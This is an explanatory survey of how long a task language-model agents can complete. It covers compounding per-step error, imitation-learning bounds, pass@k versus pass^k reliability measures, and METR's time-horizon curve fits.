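# How far language-model agents can go: error over long tasks, gains from better models, and what scaffolding adds

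## What an agent is and what could limit it

A language-model agent is a computer system that uses a large language model to carry out tasks with many steps. The model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text. On its own, it answers a question and stops. In an agent, ordinary software gives the model a task, runs the command the model writes in reply, and feeds back the result. The model then writes another command, and the cycle repeats until the task ends. Developers have built agents that repair software, handle customer-service requests and analyse data.

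Researchers disagree about how long a task a language-model agent can finish. Some argue that small mistakes must accumulate until the agent has almost no chance of finishing a long task, or that mathematics rules out certain tasks altogether. Others expect better models, or better software around them, to keep raising the limit. Some of the disagreement arises because both camps mix several senses of "long", "success" and "limit".

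### One bug fix from start to finish

Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025) published the record of a small repair in *SWE-rebench*, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) made from real programming problems. The model, GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025, was working on scikit-rf, a Python library for radio-frequency engineering. A user had spotted a mistake in a plotting function. The function divides by 1 − y, so it first has to shift any y that equals 1 by a tiny amount. Two lines checked x where they should have checked y.

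The run took eight replies from the model. In the first, it reasoned briefly and gave a command to search for the function's name. The software ran the search and returned a file and a line number, 4,830. The model opened the file at that line in its second reply and replaced the two faulty lines in its third. It used the next three to list nested directories until it found the project's tests, then ran them in the seventh. In the eighth, it went through a checklist, wrote that there were no new errors, and issued a "submit" command, which ended the run.

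*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Software first converts the text into *tokens*, whole numbers that each stand for an entry in the model's vocabulary, often a short word or part of one. The model produces new tokens, which the software turns back into text. If that text requests a *tool*, such as a file search or a test run, the software runs the tool, adds the output to the end of the conversation, and sends the whole conversation to the model again. The *context* is everything the model receives in one call, and the *context window* is the maximum number of tokens in a call, including both input and output. When the conversation nears that limit, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, which is called *compaction*.

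All the software around the model is the *scaffold*, or harness. In the scikit-rf run, it included a set of editing commands, a rule that each reply contain exactly one command, a worked example and the closing checklist. The *underlying model* is the trained network, including any training in reasoning or tool use. Many current models are *reasoning models*, trained to write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model and a harness, and divides the harness's work into six jobs: presenting observations, assembling context, running the loop, carrying out actions, storing state and checking results. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) uses "agent" more narrowly, for the model and its prompting. The wider sense, model plus scaffold, fits the measurements better because a benchmark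 run can only score the two together.

A Codex run ends when the model returns a message without a tool request, and the scikit-rf run ended on a command the model issued. In both cases the model's output determines when the work counts as finished, and that output can be wrong. Benchmarks therefore add a *verifier*, which is anything that can tell a correct result from a wrong one. *SWE-Touch* (2026) gives the usual rule for bug fixes. A run is a sequence of actions and observations, (a₁, o₁), …, (a_T, o_T), that leaves the code in some final state. The fix succeeds if, in that state, every test that failed before now passes and every test that passed before still does. In mathematics, a proof checker serves as the verifier. A strategy memo or a design may have no verifier other than an expert's opinion.

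### Three meanings of "long"

The scikit-rf repair was short by anyone's standard. For bigger jobs the standards come apart.

One of them is the number of *steps*. A step is a unit of progress in a task, but the unit varies between studies, so a claim that an agent can manage a thousand steps means little without knowing the unit. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 100 difficult programming tasks, counts each model reply as a step. By that count, the scikit-rf run had eight steps. Bolin uses "turn" for everything between a user's message and the agent's final answer, which can include hundreds of tool calls. In a puzzle, a step may be a single move.

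The number of steps depends on the model as well as the task. On the same 100 tasks, Vrdoljak and colleagues recorded a median of 33 steps per run for GPT-6 Astra and 160 for Claude Opus 5.5, although the two models' average scores did not differ significantly. One model may write a whole script in a single reply, while another uses a reply to list a directory.

A second standard is the number of tokens in context. A task of many steps can keep this number small if the scaffold summarises old material as it goes, though the summary may drop a detail that matters later. A single question about a thousand-page document can fill the context in one step. Chen and colleagues warn that the literature often confuses context length with the number of steps, and also with long-term memory, meaning whether information survives from one session to the next. The total number of tokens used over a whole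 run is a separate quantity, and it varies widely. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) notes that two runs from an identical prompt can differ thirtyfold.

The third standard is the time that a skilled human would need. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, uses it in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. An agent's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR estimates it from the agent's results on tasks of many lengths. The agent is typically several times faster than the human, partly because it takes fewer actions, so a two-hour horizon is not the time the agent spends working. The human that METR has in mind is a capable newcomer with little knowledge of the project, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may not be able to replace two hours of an experienced employee's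 day.

METR also requires a task to be coherent. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. Debugging a complex system cannot be split up this way, because each repair exposes the next fault.

Human time and agent effort are only loosely related. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) compares experts' time estimates for 500 bug fixes with the number of tokens agents used on them. The rank correlation was 0.32, where 1 means the two orderings agree completely and 0 means they are unrelated. About 11% of the fixes that experts estimated at more than an hour took fewer tokens than the average fix estimated at under 15 minutes.

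Arguments about accumulating error usually concern the *step horizon*, the number of steps an agent completes without a fatal error at a stated success rate, but the best-known measurements are in hours of human work. Converting between the two requires assuming how many steps an agent takes to do an hour of human work, and that number changes with the model.

### Three meanings of "success"

Models choose their tokens partly at random, so the same agent can fix a bug in one run and fail in the next. The simplest measure, pass@1, is the success rate over a single attempt. Another, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. In *τ-bench*, a test of customer-service agents, Yao and colleagues (2024) added pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed. They wanted to measure consistency in work where every customer should get the right answer.

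If an agent has a probability p of succeeding on each independent attempt at a task, its chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts (pass@k) is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and its chance of succeeding in all k (pass^k) is p^k. When p is 90%, an agent given five attempts is almost certain to succeed at least once but has only a 59% chance of succeeding every time. When p is 50%, those chances are 97% and 3%.

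Averages over a set of tasks hide a further difference. Imagine three agents that each succeed in half of all attempts:

| How successes spread over the tasks | One attempt | At least one of five | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task has a 50% chance | 50% | 97% | 3% |
| A third always succeed, a third never do, a third have a 50% chance | 50% | 66% | 34% |
| Half always succeed, half never do | 50% | 50% | 50% |

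More attempts greatly help the agent in the top row but don't help the one in the bottom row at all. METR describes a pattern close to the middle row for an agent built on GPT-5, a 2025 model, on tasks that take an expert 90 minutes to three hours.

The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. In tests by Vrdoljak and colleagues, which ran each of 100 tasks five times, Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit in 26.6% of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 23.4%. Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once on 47 tasks, compared with 36 for Astra, but Astra did so in all five runs on 15 tasks, compared with 9 for Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 is the better choice for someone who can make several attempts and has a verifier to pick out a correct one, while Astra is better when the same job has to come out right every time.

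Researchers estimate these quantities from a limited number of runs. The standard estimate of pass@k is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain at least one success, and for pass^k it is the share that contain only successes. Three successes in five runs give a pass@2 of 90% and a pass^2 of 30%. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) stresses that zero observed successes do not imply zero probability of success. An agent with a 10% chance per attempt fails five times in a row 59% of the time, so five failures are weak evidence that it cannot do a task. Yet many papers report only pass@1, often from a single run, according to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026).

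The success rate an agent needs depends on the work. METR (2026) cautions that its own measure, the 50% time horizon, does not mean that people can hand over every task shorter than that horizon. Where errors have serious consequences and are hard to detect, an agent may need to succeed more than 98% of the time before automation is worthwhile.

### Three kinds of limit

Someone who says agents "cannot" do long tasks may be making any of three claims, each of which needs a different kind of support.

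The strongest claim is that no system of a certain type can do the task, no matter how large the model is or how well it is trained. Only a mathematical argument can establish this. One might prove, for example, that a network with a fixed amount of computation per token cannot solve every instance of a problem that gets harder as it gets larger. Such a proof covers only the system it defines, so a result about one pass through a network may not apply to an agent that writes down intermediate results, reads them back and runs a calculator. A system that cannot solve *every* instance may also still solve nearly all the ones that people care about.

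A weaker claim is that the success rate must fall as tasks get longer if the *per-step error rate* stays constant and no mistake can be undone. This rate is the probability that a step is wrong when the work so far is right. A better model has a lower error rate, so it can complete longer tasks at the same success rate. Under these assumptions, an agent could complete a task of any given length if its error rate were low enough.

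The assumptions can fail in both directions. In the scikit-rf run, a wrong edit might have broken a test, and the model could then have corrected the edit. Noticing and undoing an earlier mistake during the same run is called *recovery*. Conversely, models may show *self-conditioning*, a tendency to make more mistakes when their own earlier mistakes are in the context. When researchers measure task length in time instead of steps, they use a *hazard rate*, the chance of failing in the next small stretch of a task, given no failure so far. This rate may rise, fall or stay level as the task goes on.

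The third claim is that an agent might be able to finish a task but cost more than the result is worth. Because the scaffold resends the conversation at every step, the total amount of text sent grows with the square of the number of steps. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, a run of n steps sends about 1,000 × n(n + 1)/2 tokens in total, or about 5 million for 100 steps and 500 million for 1,000. As Bolin explains, providers can store the computation for the unchanged beginning of a conversation, so that the cost of running the model grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps. Compaction also helps by shortening the conversation itself. Repeated attempts add to the cost. At a success rate of 1%, an agent needs a hundred attempts on average, so a falling success rate can make a task too expensive even when a perfect verifier is available.

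Forecasters care which of these limits holds because many of them extend past trends. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) revisits a forecast from that January that METR's time horizons would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, based largely on extending their past growth. By March, Cotra already thought this much too low. An impossibility proof would cap such a trend for the tasks it covers, no matter how much anyone spends. If the obstacle is the error rate, the trend can continue as long as new models make fewer mistakes or recover from more of them. If it is cost, much depends on the price of computing. Other forecasters convert a *capability index*, a single score computed from a model's results on many benchmarks, into a time horizon. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) objects that these extrapolations give far longer tasks than agents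 manage in everyday work inside OpenAI and Google.

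## The argument that small errors multiply

The best-known argument that language models must fail at long tasks takes one line of algebra. Yann LeCun, a professor at New York University who was then also Meta's chief AI scientist, showed it on a slide at Harvard in March 2024, in a lecture called *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024). Suppose each token that a model writes has a probability e of taking the text outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

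P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

With e = 0.01, the model gets 99 tokens in 100 right, yet an answer of 200 tokens, roughly a long paragraph, is fully correct only 13% of the time. At 1,000 tokens the chance is about one in 23,000. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) gives a rule of thumb that the chance of a fully correct answer halves about every 0.69/e tokens, which is about 70 tokens at an error rate of 1% and 700 at 0.1%. A smaller e therefore delays the decline, but for any fixed e above zero, a long enough answer almost certainly contains an error.

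LeCun drew the possible token sequences as a tree, with the correct answers as a small part of it. A wrong token puts the model on a branch outside that part, and the formula includes no chance of returning. Beneath the formula, LeCun wrote, "It's not fixable (without a major redesign)." For the redesign, LeCun proposes a system that uses a learned model of the world to predict the results of possible actions and searches for a sequence of actions that reaches its goal.

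The slide listed no conditions. In an interview the same year, LeCun granted that treating errors as independent is a strong assumption (Sawtell-Rickson, *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, 2025). By September 2025 the slide included the words "assuming independence of errors", according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. LeCun, now executive chairman of the company AMI Labs (LeCun and Manyika, *Learning Abstractions*, 2026), did not change his conclusion. In an April 2026 talk at Brown University, he still held that large language models are not the future of AI (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026).

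### What the formula assumes

The algebra is correct, so the dispute is about the premises. Miranda lists three: errors are independent, their rate is constant, and an error can never be undone. The formula also depends on a fourth premise, that tokens are the right unit to count.

The argument does not require errors to be independent if e is the error rate at each token after a correct beginning. The chance that a whole answer is correct equals the chance that the first token is right, times the chance that the second is right given a correct first, and so on. If each of those chances is 1 − e, the product over n tokens is (1 − e)^n. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) state the argument in this form in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*.

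The formula requires errors to be independent when its error rate is the share of wrong tokens found in a sample of outputs. If that share is 1% but the errors cluster, the result is too pessimistic. For example, if wrong tokens come in runs of ten, a run starts only once in every 1,000 tokens on average, and a 200-token answer has an 82% chance of containing no errors, rather than the 13% the formula gives. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, expect such clusters because a model that has made a false claim tends to keep writing text that fits it.

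The error rate is probably not constant either, since models are far more certain of some tokens than of others. Researchers measure this uncertainty as *entropy*, which is zero when the model gives one token all the probability and rises as the probability spreads over more tokens. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) found high entropy in only a minority of tokens, often words such as "however", "thus" and "because", where the reasoning can change direction. The model was nearly certain of word endings and fragments of code or formulas. In *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026), the least uncertain 60% of tokens contributed almost nothing to the total entropy.

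Entropy is a poor guide to where the mistakes are, though. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) notes that some confident tokens are errors. Uncertainty can also be harmless, as in an example from *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) where a model is uncertain between "company" and "company's" but either would do. That paper proposes a more direct test, in which one swaps a token, lets the model continue, and sees whether the outcome changes. In *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025), fewer than 10% of the high-entropy tokens were related to planning.

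If the average error rate stays the same, an answer is slightly less likely to be flawless when the risk varies from token to token. Long answers are flawless more often than the formula predicts only if the average rate falls as answers get longer. The rate can also rise with length, as it did in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) when models kept a running sum.

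For agents, the most doubtful premise is that an error can never be undone. The writer Gwern disputed it in 2023, in a comment on the forum essay *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*. A model that reasons in writing can write a wrong intermediate answer and later correct it. The chance of a wrong final answer then rises with the error and falls with the correction, which the formula does not allow.

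The formula still holds if such a text counts as never having left the set of correct answers, because a correction was still to come. But e then means the probability of an error that the model will never repair, and nobody can estimate that by counting wrong tokens.

The same essay quotes a forum user who sided with LeCun and gave an example from chess, in which a model analysing a game wrongly writes that a queen has been captured. Chess books do not contain this kind of mistake, so the model has learned to treat the text in front of it as correct, and it plans its next moves around the false capture. The user later repeated the experiment with the newer GPT-4, which made errors less often and played legal moves for much longer, but still lost track of the board eventually and did not repair the error.

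An agent's tools give it information beyond its own text, such as the result of a failed test. Miranda therefore asks whether LeCun's formula fits a model working with a verifier, such as a proof checker that rejects a bad step and lets the model try another. Miranda suggests comparing the formula with an alternative in which a run can go wrong and then recover. If the alternative fits better, LeCun's algebra is still correct, but it doesn't describe the systems people use.

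Finally, tokens are an awkward unit for measuring an agent's risk. Majumdar (2026) points out in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* that two programs with different variable names can both meet a specification. Comparing an output with one reference text would therefore count harmless differences as errors. LeCun avoids this problem by referring to a *set* of correct answers. A harder problem is that length depends on the model. On the tasks used by Vrdoljak and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 typically took about five times as many steps as GPT-6 Astra for a similar average score. If every step carried a risk of ruining the task, Opus 5.5 would need an error rate per step about a fifth of Astra's to do equally well. It seems more likely that much of the risk lies in a few decisions that both models had to make.

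### Do only a few tokens matter?

Arbuzov and colleagues build this idea into a new formula. They divide the n tokens of an answer into k *key tokens*, whose correctness depends on distant context or general knowledge, and n − k others, which grammar and the preceding text largely settle. Factual claims and logical connectives are key tokens. With a separate error rate for each group,

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n − k)

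They expect e_non, the error rate on non-key tokens, to approach zero as the context fills up, so almost all errors would come from key tokens. The risk of error over a long output would then depend on how fast the number of key tokens, k, grows with the total number of tokens, n. The table assumes a 1% error rate on key tokens, none on the others, and ten key tokens among the first hundred.

| How the number of key tokens grows | 100 tokens | 10,000 tokens | 1,000,000 tokens |
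|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to length | 90% | 0.004% | practically zero |
| With the square root of length | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| With the logarithm of length | 90% | 82% | 74% |
| Not at all after the first ten | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Arbuzov and colleagues argue for the lower three rows. In the last row, a million-token answer is as reliable as a hundred-token answer once the model has got its few important decisions right.

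Accuracy falls more slowly here because k, the number of key tokens, grows slowly as answers get longer. Concentrating the same number of errors in fewer tokens does not improve accuracy. Suppose 1% of all tokens are wrong and every error falls on the 9% that are key. Each key token then has an error rate of 11%, and a 200-token answer with 18 key tokens is correct 12% of the time, compared with 13% under the original formula.

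The evidence that k grows slowly is thin. Arbuzov and colleagues rely on a 2024 measurement by Fang and colleagues, who found that about 9% of the tokens in natural text depend noticeably on distant context. But if the share is 9% at every length, k grows in proportion to n, and the table's top row applies. To support a k that levels off, Arbuzov and colleagues cite a method that compresses a model's input by 99% and loses less than 1.5% in accuracy. This shows how little of a text a model may need to read, but not how many decisions it must make while writing, and a long debugging job keeps requiring new decisions. Arbuzov and colleagues concede that nobody has yet measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark, and that they have not fitted their curves to data.

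Majumdar proves bounds on accumulated error based on how the parts of a correct output depend on one another. The error has an upper bound if each token depends mainly on its neighbours, and a lower bound if dependencies run across the whole output. The error is smaller if a perfect verifier periodically checks the output and corrects any mistakes it finds. Majumdar puts code in the first group and free-form writing in the second. The classification of code seems right for a short function, but in a large program a change to one file can break a distant one.

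### An older result about copying an expert

Robotics researchers encountered a version of this problem long before capable language models existed. In *imitation learning*, a program learns to act by copying an expert's recorded decisions. A program trained to drive this way faces a difficulty that an ordinary image classifier does not, because its steering determines what it sees next. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, analyzed how much this can worsen the learner's performance.

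Suppose the learner disagrees with the expert in a fraction ε of the situations that the *expert* encounters. The task has T steps, and each step incurs a loss between 0 and 1. Ross and Bagnell proved that the learner's expected total loss exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. They also showed that the extra loss can grow with the square of T, so no better general guarantee of this kind exists.

One factor of T comes from the number of chances to make a first mistake, and the other from the number of steps that can go wrong after it. A good driver never ends up on the grass, so the recordings contain no example of getting off it, and a learner that makes one mistake may go wrong at every remaining step. If ε is 0.1%, a task of 100 steps has about 5 wrong steps on average in this worst case, and a task of 200 steps has about 19. If mistakes had no effect on later steps, the averages would be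 0.1 and 0.2.

LeCun's formula and this bound describe the same kind of failure, but LeCun asks whether the whole answer is correct, while Ross and Bagnell add up the loss at every step. If a task is scored only once, at the end, the expected loss is no more than the chance of making any mistake, which is at most Tε, or 10% in the 100-step example. The square appears when each step after a mistake adds its own loss.

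The remedy is to train the learner in the situations that its own mistakes lead to. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes a method for this called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". The learner first trains on recordings of the expert. It then attempts the task itself, and the expert labels the right action for every situation it reached. These labels are added to the earlier data, a new version of the learner trains on all of it, and the cycle repeats. In the case of driving, the data soon include views from the grass beside the road, along with the expert's steering to get back onto it.

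DAgger brings the extra cost down to about uTε plus a constant, where ε is the best error rate a learner can achieve over all the situations collected in training, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When the expert can recover within a few steps, u doesn't depend on the length of the task, so the extra cost grows in proportion to T. When one action can ruin everything that follows, u can be as large as T, and the extra cost can again grow with the square of T. For a software agent, u is small when its mistakes are edits it can revert, and very large when it can delete the only copy of a database.

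The guarantee also requires an expert to judge every situation the learner gets into, and the number of training rounds must grow roughly in proportion to uT. The proof assumes that the training loss is strongly convex (shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point), which is not generally true for neural networks.

A language model that learns from human text is in much the same position as the learner before DAgger. The forum user who defended LeCun drew this parallel and thought DAgger's remedy was hopeless for language models, because people would have to correct so many mistakes that the collection of corrections would be many times larger than the internet. Developers have since avoided the need for such a collection by using *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts tasks itself and training makes the attempts that score well more likely. The model therefore encounters the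 consequences of its own mistakes, but it gets no expert advice at each step, so DAgger's guarantee does not apply.

Even plain copying may do better than the quadratic bound suggests. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) studied learners trained to give the expert's recorded actions the highest possible probability, which is also how language models learn from text. They analysed whole runs instead of starting from the error at an average step. They assumed that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, and that the learner uses one set of parameters throughout and can match the expert. Under these assumptions, for a given number of recorded runs, the loss grows at most in proportion to T when every step counts, and need not grow with T when the total payoff is fixed.

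Foster and colleagues tested this on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game. Longer tasks did not increase the loss, and in the Atari game they slightly reduced it. Experiments with language generation gave broadly similar but less clear results. Some experts do not always act the same way, just as human writers do not always continue a sentence the same way. For such experts, Foster and colleagues prove that quadratic growth is unavoidable in general, but that growth becomes linear again if mistakes are recoverable, a condition similar to DAgger's.

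### Faults that are there from the start

These results mostly concern a learner that is nearly right at each step but whose small errors accumulate. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that the bigger danger may be a model that never learned to take the right step. They distinguish two meanings of next-token prediction. A model generating text reads its own earlier tokens, while a model in training reads the correct earlier tokens and learns to predict the next one, a procedure called *teacher forcing*. A model can learn a good plan in training and still make occasional errors that snowball during generation. Software that checks each step and backtracks could correct those errors, but it may not help a model that learned the wrong thing in training.

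They demonstrate this with a simple puzzle. Several paths of equal length lead from a central point, and each point has a number. The model receives a shuffled list of the links and the numbers of the centre and the goal, which lies at the end of one path. It has to write out the route from the centre to the goal. The easy way to find the route is to start at the goal and trace the single path back.

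Under teacher forcing, the models did not learn this. In training they could see the correct route up to the current point, so they could find each next point by looking up one link, without considering the goal. This shortcut works everywhere except at the first point after the centre, where the model has to choose a path. Once the models had learned the shortcut, too little training signal remained to teach them how to choose.

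Bachmann and Nagarajan trained several models on up to 200,000 such puzzles until they got every training example right. On new puzzles of the same shape, the models did no better than picking a path at random, solving about 50% with two paths and 20% with five. This was true of a small transformer trained from scratch, of GPT-2 Large, which had already learned from ordinary text, and of Mamba, which has a different design. When the models had to write the route backwards, from goal to centre, even those trained from scratch could solve the task.

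LeCun's formula misdescribes this failure because nearly all the error comes from one decision. Once the model has made that decision, a longer path adds almost no risk. Averaging the error over all the tokens would give a small e and hide the cause. Lowering the error rate on the easy tokens would not help, but having the model write the route in a different order does. A reasoning model could in principle trace the route backwards in its notes before answering, which Bachmann and Nagarajan's models had no opportunity to do. Their experiment therefore shows that one way of training can fail to teach this task, but it does not establish what current agents can learn.

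### From error rate to step horizon

LeCun's formula gives the success rate for a task of known length. Sinha and colleagues turn it around and ask how long a task can be. Write p for the accuracy of a single step, so that p = 1 − e, and s for the success rate that someone requires. The longest manageable task has H steps, where p^H = s. Taking logarithms of both sides gives the step horizon:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

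They keep LeCun's assumptions of independent errors, a constant rate and no self-correction, and offer the result as an illustration. It yields these horizons, in steps:

| Accuracy per step | 50% success | 90% success | 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 1 | less than 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 10 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 105 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 1,054 | 100 |

Down each column, the horizon grows about tenfold with each tenfold cut in the error rate, because H is close to ln(1/s)/e when errors are small. Across each row, the horizon shrinks quickly as the required success rate rises. Whatever its accuracy, an agent that must succeed 99% of the time can take on tasks only one sixty-ninth as long as those it completes half the time. At METR's 98% for high-stakes work, the tasks can be about one thirty-fourth as long.

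A pessimist can point to how much accuracy long tasks demand. To complete 10,000 steps half the time, an agent can make only about one fatal error per 14,000 steps. To complete them 99% of the time, it can make only about one per million. Reducing the error rate also brings only a proportional gain. Halving it, which the forum user called "a truly outstanding feat", only doubles the length of text a model can write coherently.

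The same relationship means that a small gain in accuracy can greatly extend an agent's horizon, the number of steps it can complete with a 50% chance of success. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.5% would barely show on a chart of test scores, but it doubles the horizon from 69 steps to 138. Sinha and colleagues calculate the accuracy an agent needs for its horizon to keep doubling. Starting from a horizon of one step, the sequence is 50%, 71%, 84%, 92%, 96%, 98%, 99%. Progress would seem to be running out to someone who watched only accuracy, because the gains shrink from 21 percentage points to about one while the horizon grows from 1 step to 64.

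Short tests are also a poor way to tell good agents apart. In 1,000 separate steps, an agent with 99.9% accuracy makes one error on average, and an agent with 99.99% accuracy most likely makes none. The two could easily get the same score by chance, even though the second has ten times the horizon of the first.

The pessimist takes a given agent and lengthens the task, so success falls exponentially. The optimist fixes the success rate and improves the agent, so the horizon grows without limit as the error rate e approaches zero. Both conclusions follow from the formula, which doesn't include how hard it is to reduce e. Steady work keeps doubling the horizon if each halving of e takes about as much work as the one before, but if each takes ten times as much, a few more doublings could exhaust any budget.

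## How success falls as tasks get longer

In METR's data, agents succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, and researchers have fitted three simple curves to this decline. The curves give nearly the same estimate of the task length at which an agent succeeds 50% of the time, but their estimates for 99% success can differ more than tenfold. They also suggest different explanations of how agents fail.

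### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) set out the original method. It uses 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program scores every result. Sixty-six are single decisions that take a person 30 seconds or less, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password. Nearly all the others take from one minute to 30 hours, including seven machine-learning problems that METR rates at eight hours each. One nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing trades run 30 times faster.

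METR measured task length by timing skilled professionals in more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, an average suited to numbers that differ by multiples (for one hour and four hours, it is two hours). Researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no human times.

Leaving out failed attempts makes tasks look shorter than they are. The bias is worst for the longest tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the forum writer ErnestScribbler (2026), accounts for the failures and raises agents' estimated horizons by 28% to 47%.

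Each agent attempts each task about eight times, and every run counts as a pass or a failure. METR then fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls. The curve is called *log-logistic* because it is an S-shaped logistic curve when plotted against the logarithm of time. The fit uses the h and β that make the agent's actual passes and failures most probable. Tasks from large families of similar tasks get less weight, so a family of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

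Rearranging the formula gives the horizon at any success rate p:

t_p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

At 80%, the term in the first brackets is a quarter, so the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon if β is 1, and shorter still if β is smaller. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. They did not think their data could support estimates at 95% or above. Such estimates would require a very large set of tasks with almost no scoring errors, because even a flawless agent would score only 99% if the scorer wrongly rejected one correct answer in a hundred.

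There is little data for the longest tasks. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which enlarged the set to 228 tasks, only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human times. A later analysis by METR (2026) estimated that 80% of individual human times fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four.

A few tasks can also change a result substantially. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 12 hours on the full task set, but 7 hours and 11 minutes without the tasks with publicly available text. METR traced almost all of the difference to a handful of open-ended optimisation problems, and simple checks showed no sign that the model had memorised them.

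### Three curves for the same data

Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest account of the decline. The hazard rate is constant, so an agent ten hours into a task is as likely to fail in the next minute as it was at the start. Success then decays like a radioactive substance, and the 50% horizon, T, is its half-life:

P(success) = 2^(−t/T)

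This is LeCun's formula with minutes of human work in place of tokens. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing a one-day task has a 25% chance of finishing a two-day task. Ord took the formula's fit to the data as indirect evidence that a task is a sequence of subtasks, that failing any subtask fails the whole task, and that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

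The curve matched METR's data about as well as the log-logistic did, with one adjustable number per agent instead of two. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) has since compared the two curves on another set of tasks, taken from a website of mathematical programming puzzles. The people METR timed did not follow a constant hazard. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. With a constant hazard, their success rate would have fallen to 6% at 12 hours, but it was still above 20%.

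Ord called for a formal statistical comparison, and Gus Hamilton carried one out in January 2026 with a *Weibull* curve, which engineers use to describe how machine parts wear out:

P(success) = 2^(−(t/T)^κ)

The additional number, κ (kappa), is the *shape*. When κ is 1, the hazard is constant and the curve matches Ord's. If κ is above 1, the hazard rises as the task goes on, as it does for an ageing machine. If κ is below 1, the hazard falls, so an agent that has survived the early part of a task is less likely to fail in each further minute. When κ is 0.6, the hazard drops by 24% with every doubling of elapsed time.

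Hamilton found a κ below 1 for every model, which means that the hazard, the chance of failing at the next moment given success so far, fell as a task went on. κ was about 0.6 to 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for humans, and it was unrelated to model size. Newer models had longer horizons because their hazard was lower throughout, not because it fell faster.

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted this result and dropped the assumption of a constant hazard rate, because κ was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have been decisive, since a curve with an extra adjustable parameter always fits at least as well.

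METR's log-logistic curve implies a hazard too. At time t, it equals β/t multiplied by the chance of having failed by then. If β is 1 or less, this hazard falls throughout, and if β is greater than 1, it rises at first and then falls. The three curves differ most on very long tasks:

| Curve | Chance of success | Hazard as the task goes on | Effect of doubling a very long task |
|---|---|---|---|
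| Constant hazard | 2^(−t/T) | Stays level | Squares the chance of success |
| Weibull, κ = 0.6 | 2^(−(t/T)^0.6) | Falls | Raises the chance to the power 1.5 |
| Log-logistic, β = 0.73 | 1 / (1 + (t/h)^0.73) | Falls | Multiplies the chance by 0.6 |

The last two curves fit the data almost equally well. In Hamilton's comparison, the Weibull fitted better for seven models and the log-logistic for another seven, with the log-logistic slightly ahead overall. METR later fitted both curves to 20 models, some as recent as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, and measured how well each predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting. A log-logistic curve with the same β for every model did best, and the Weibull did about as well as METR's standard log-logistic.

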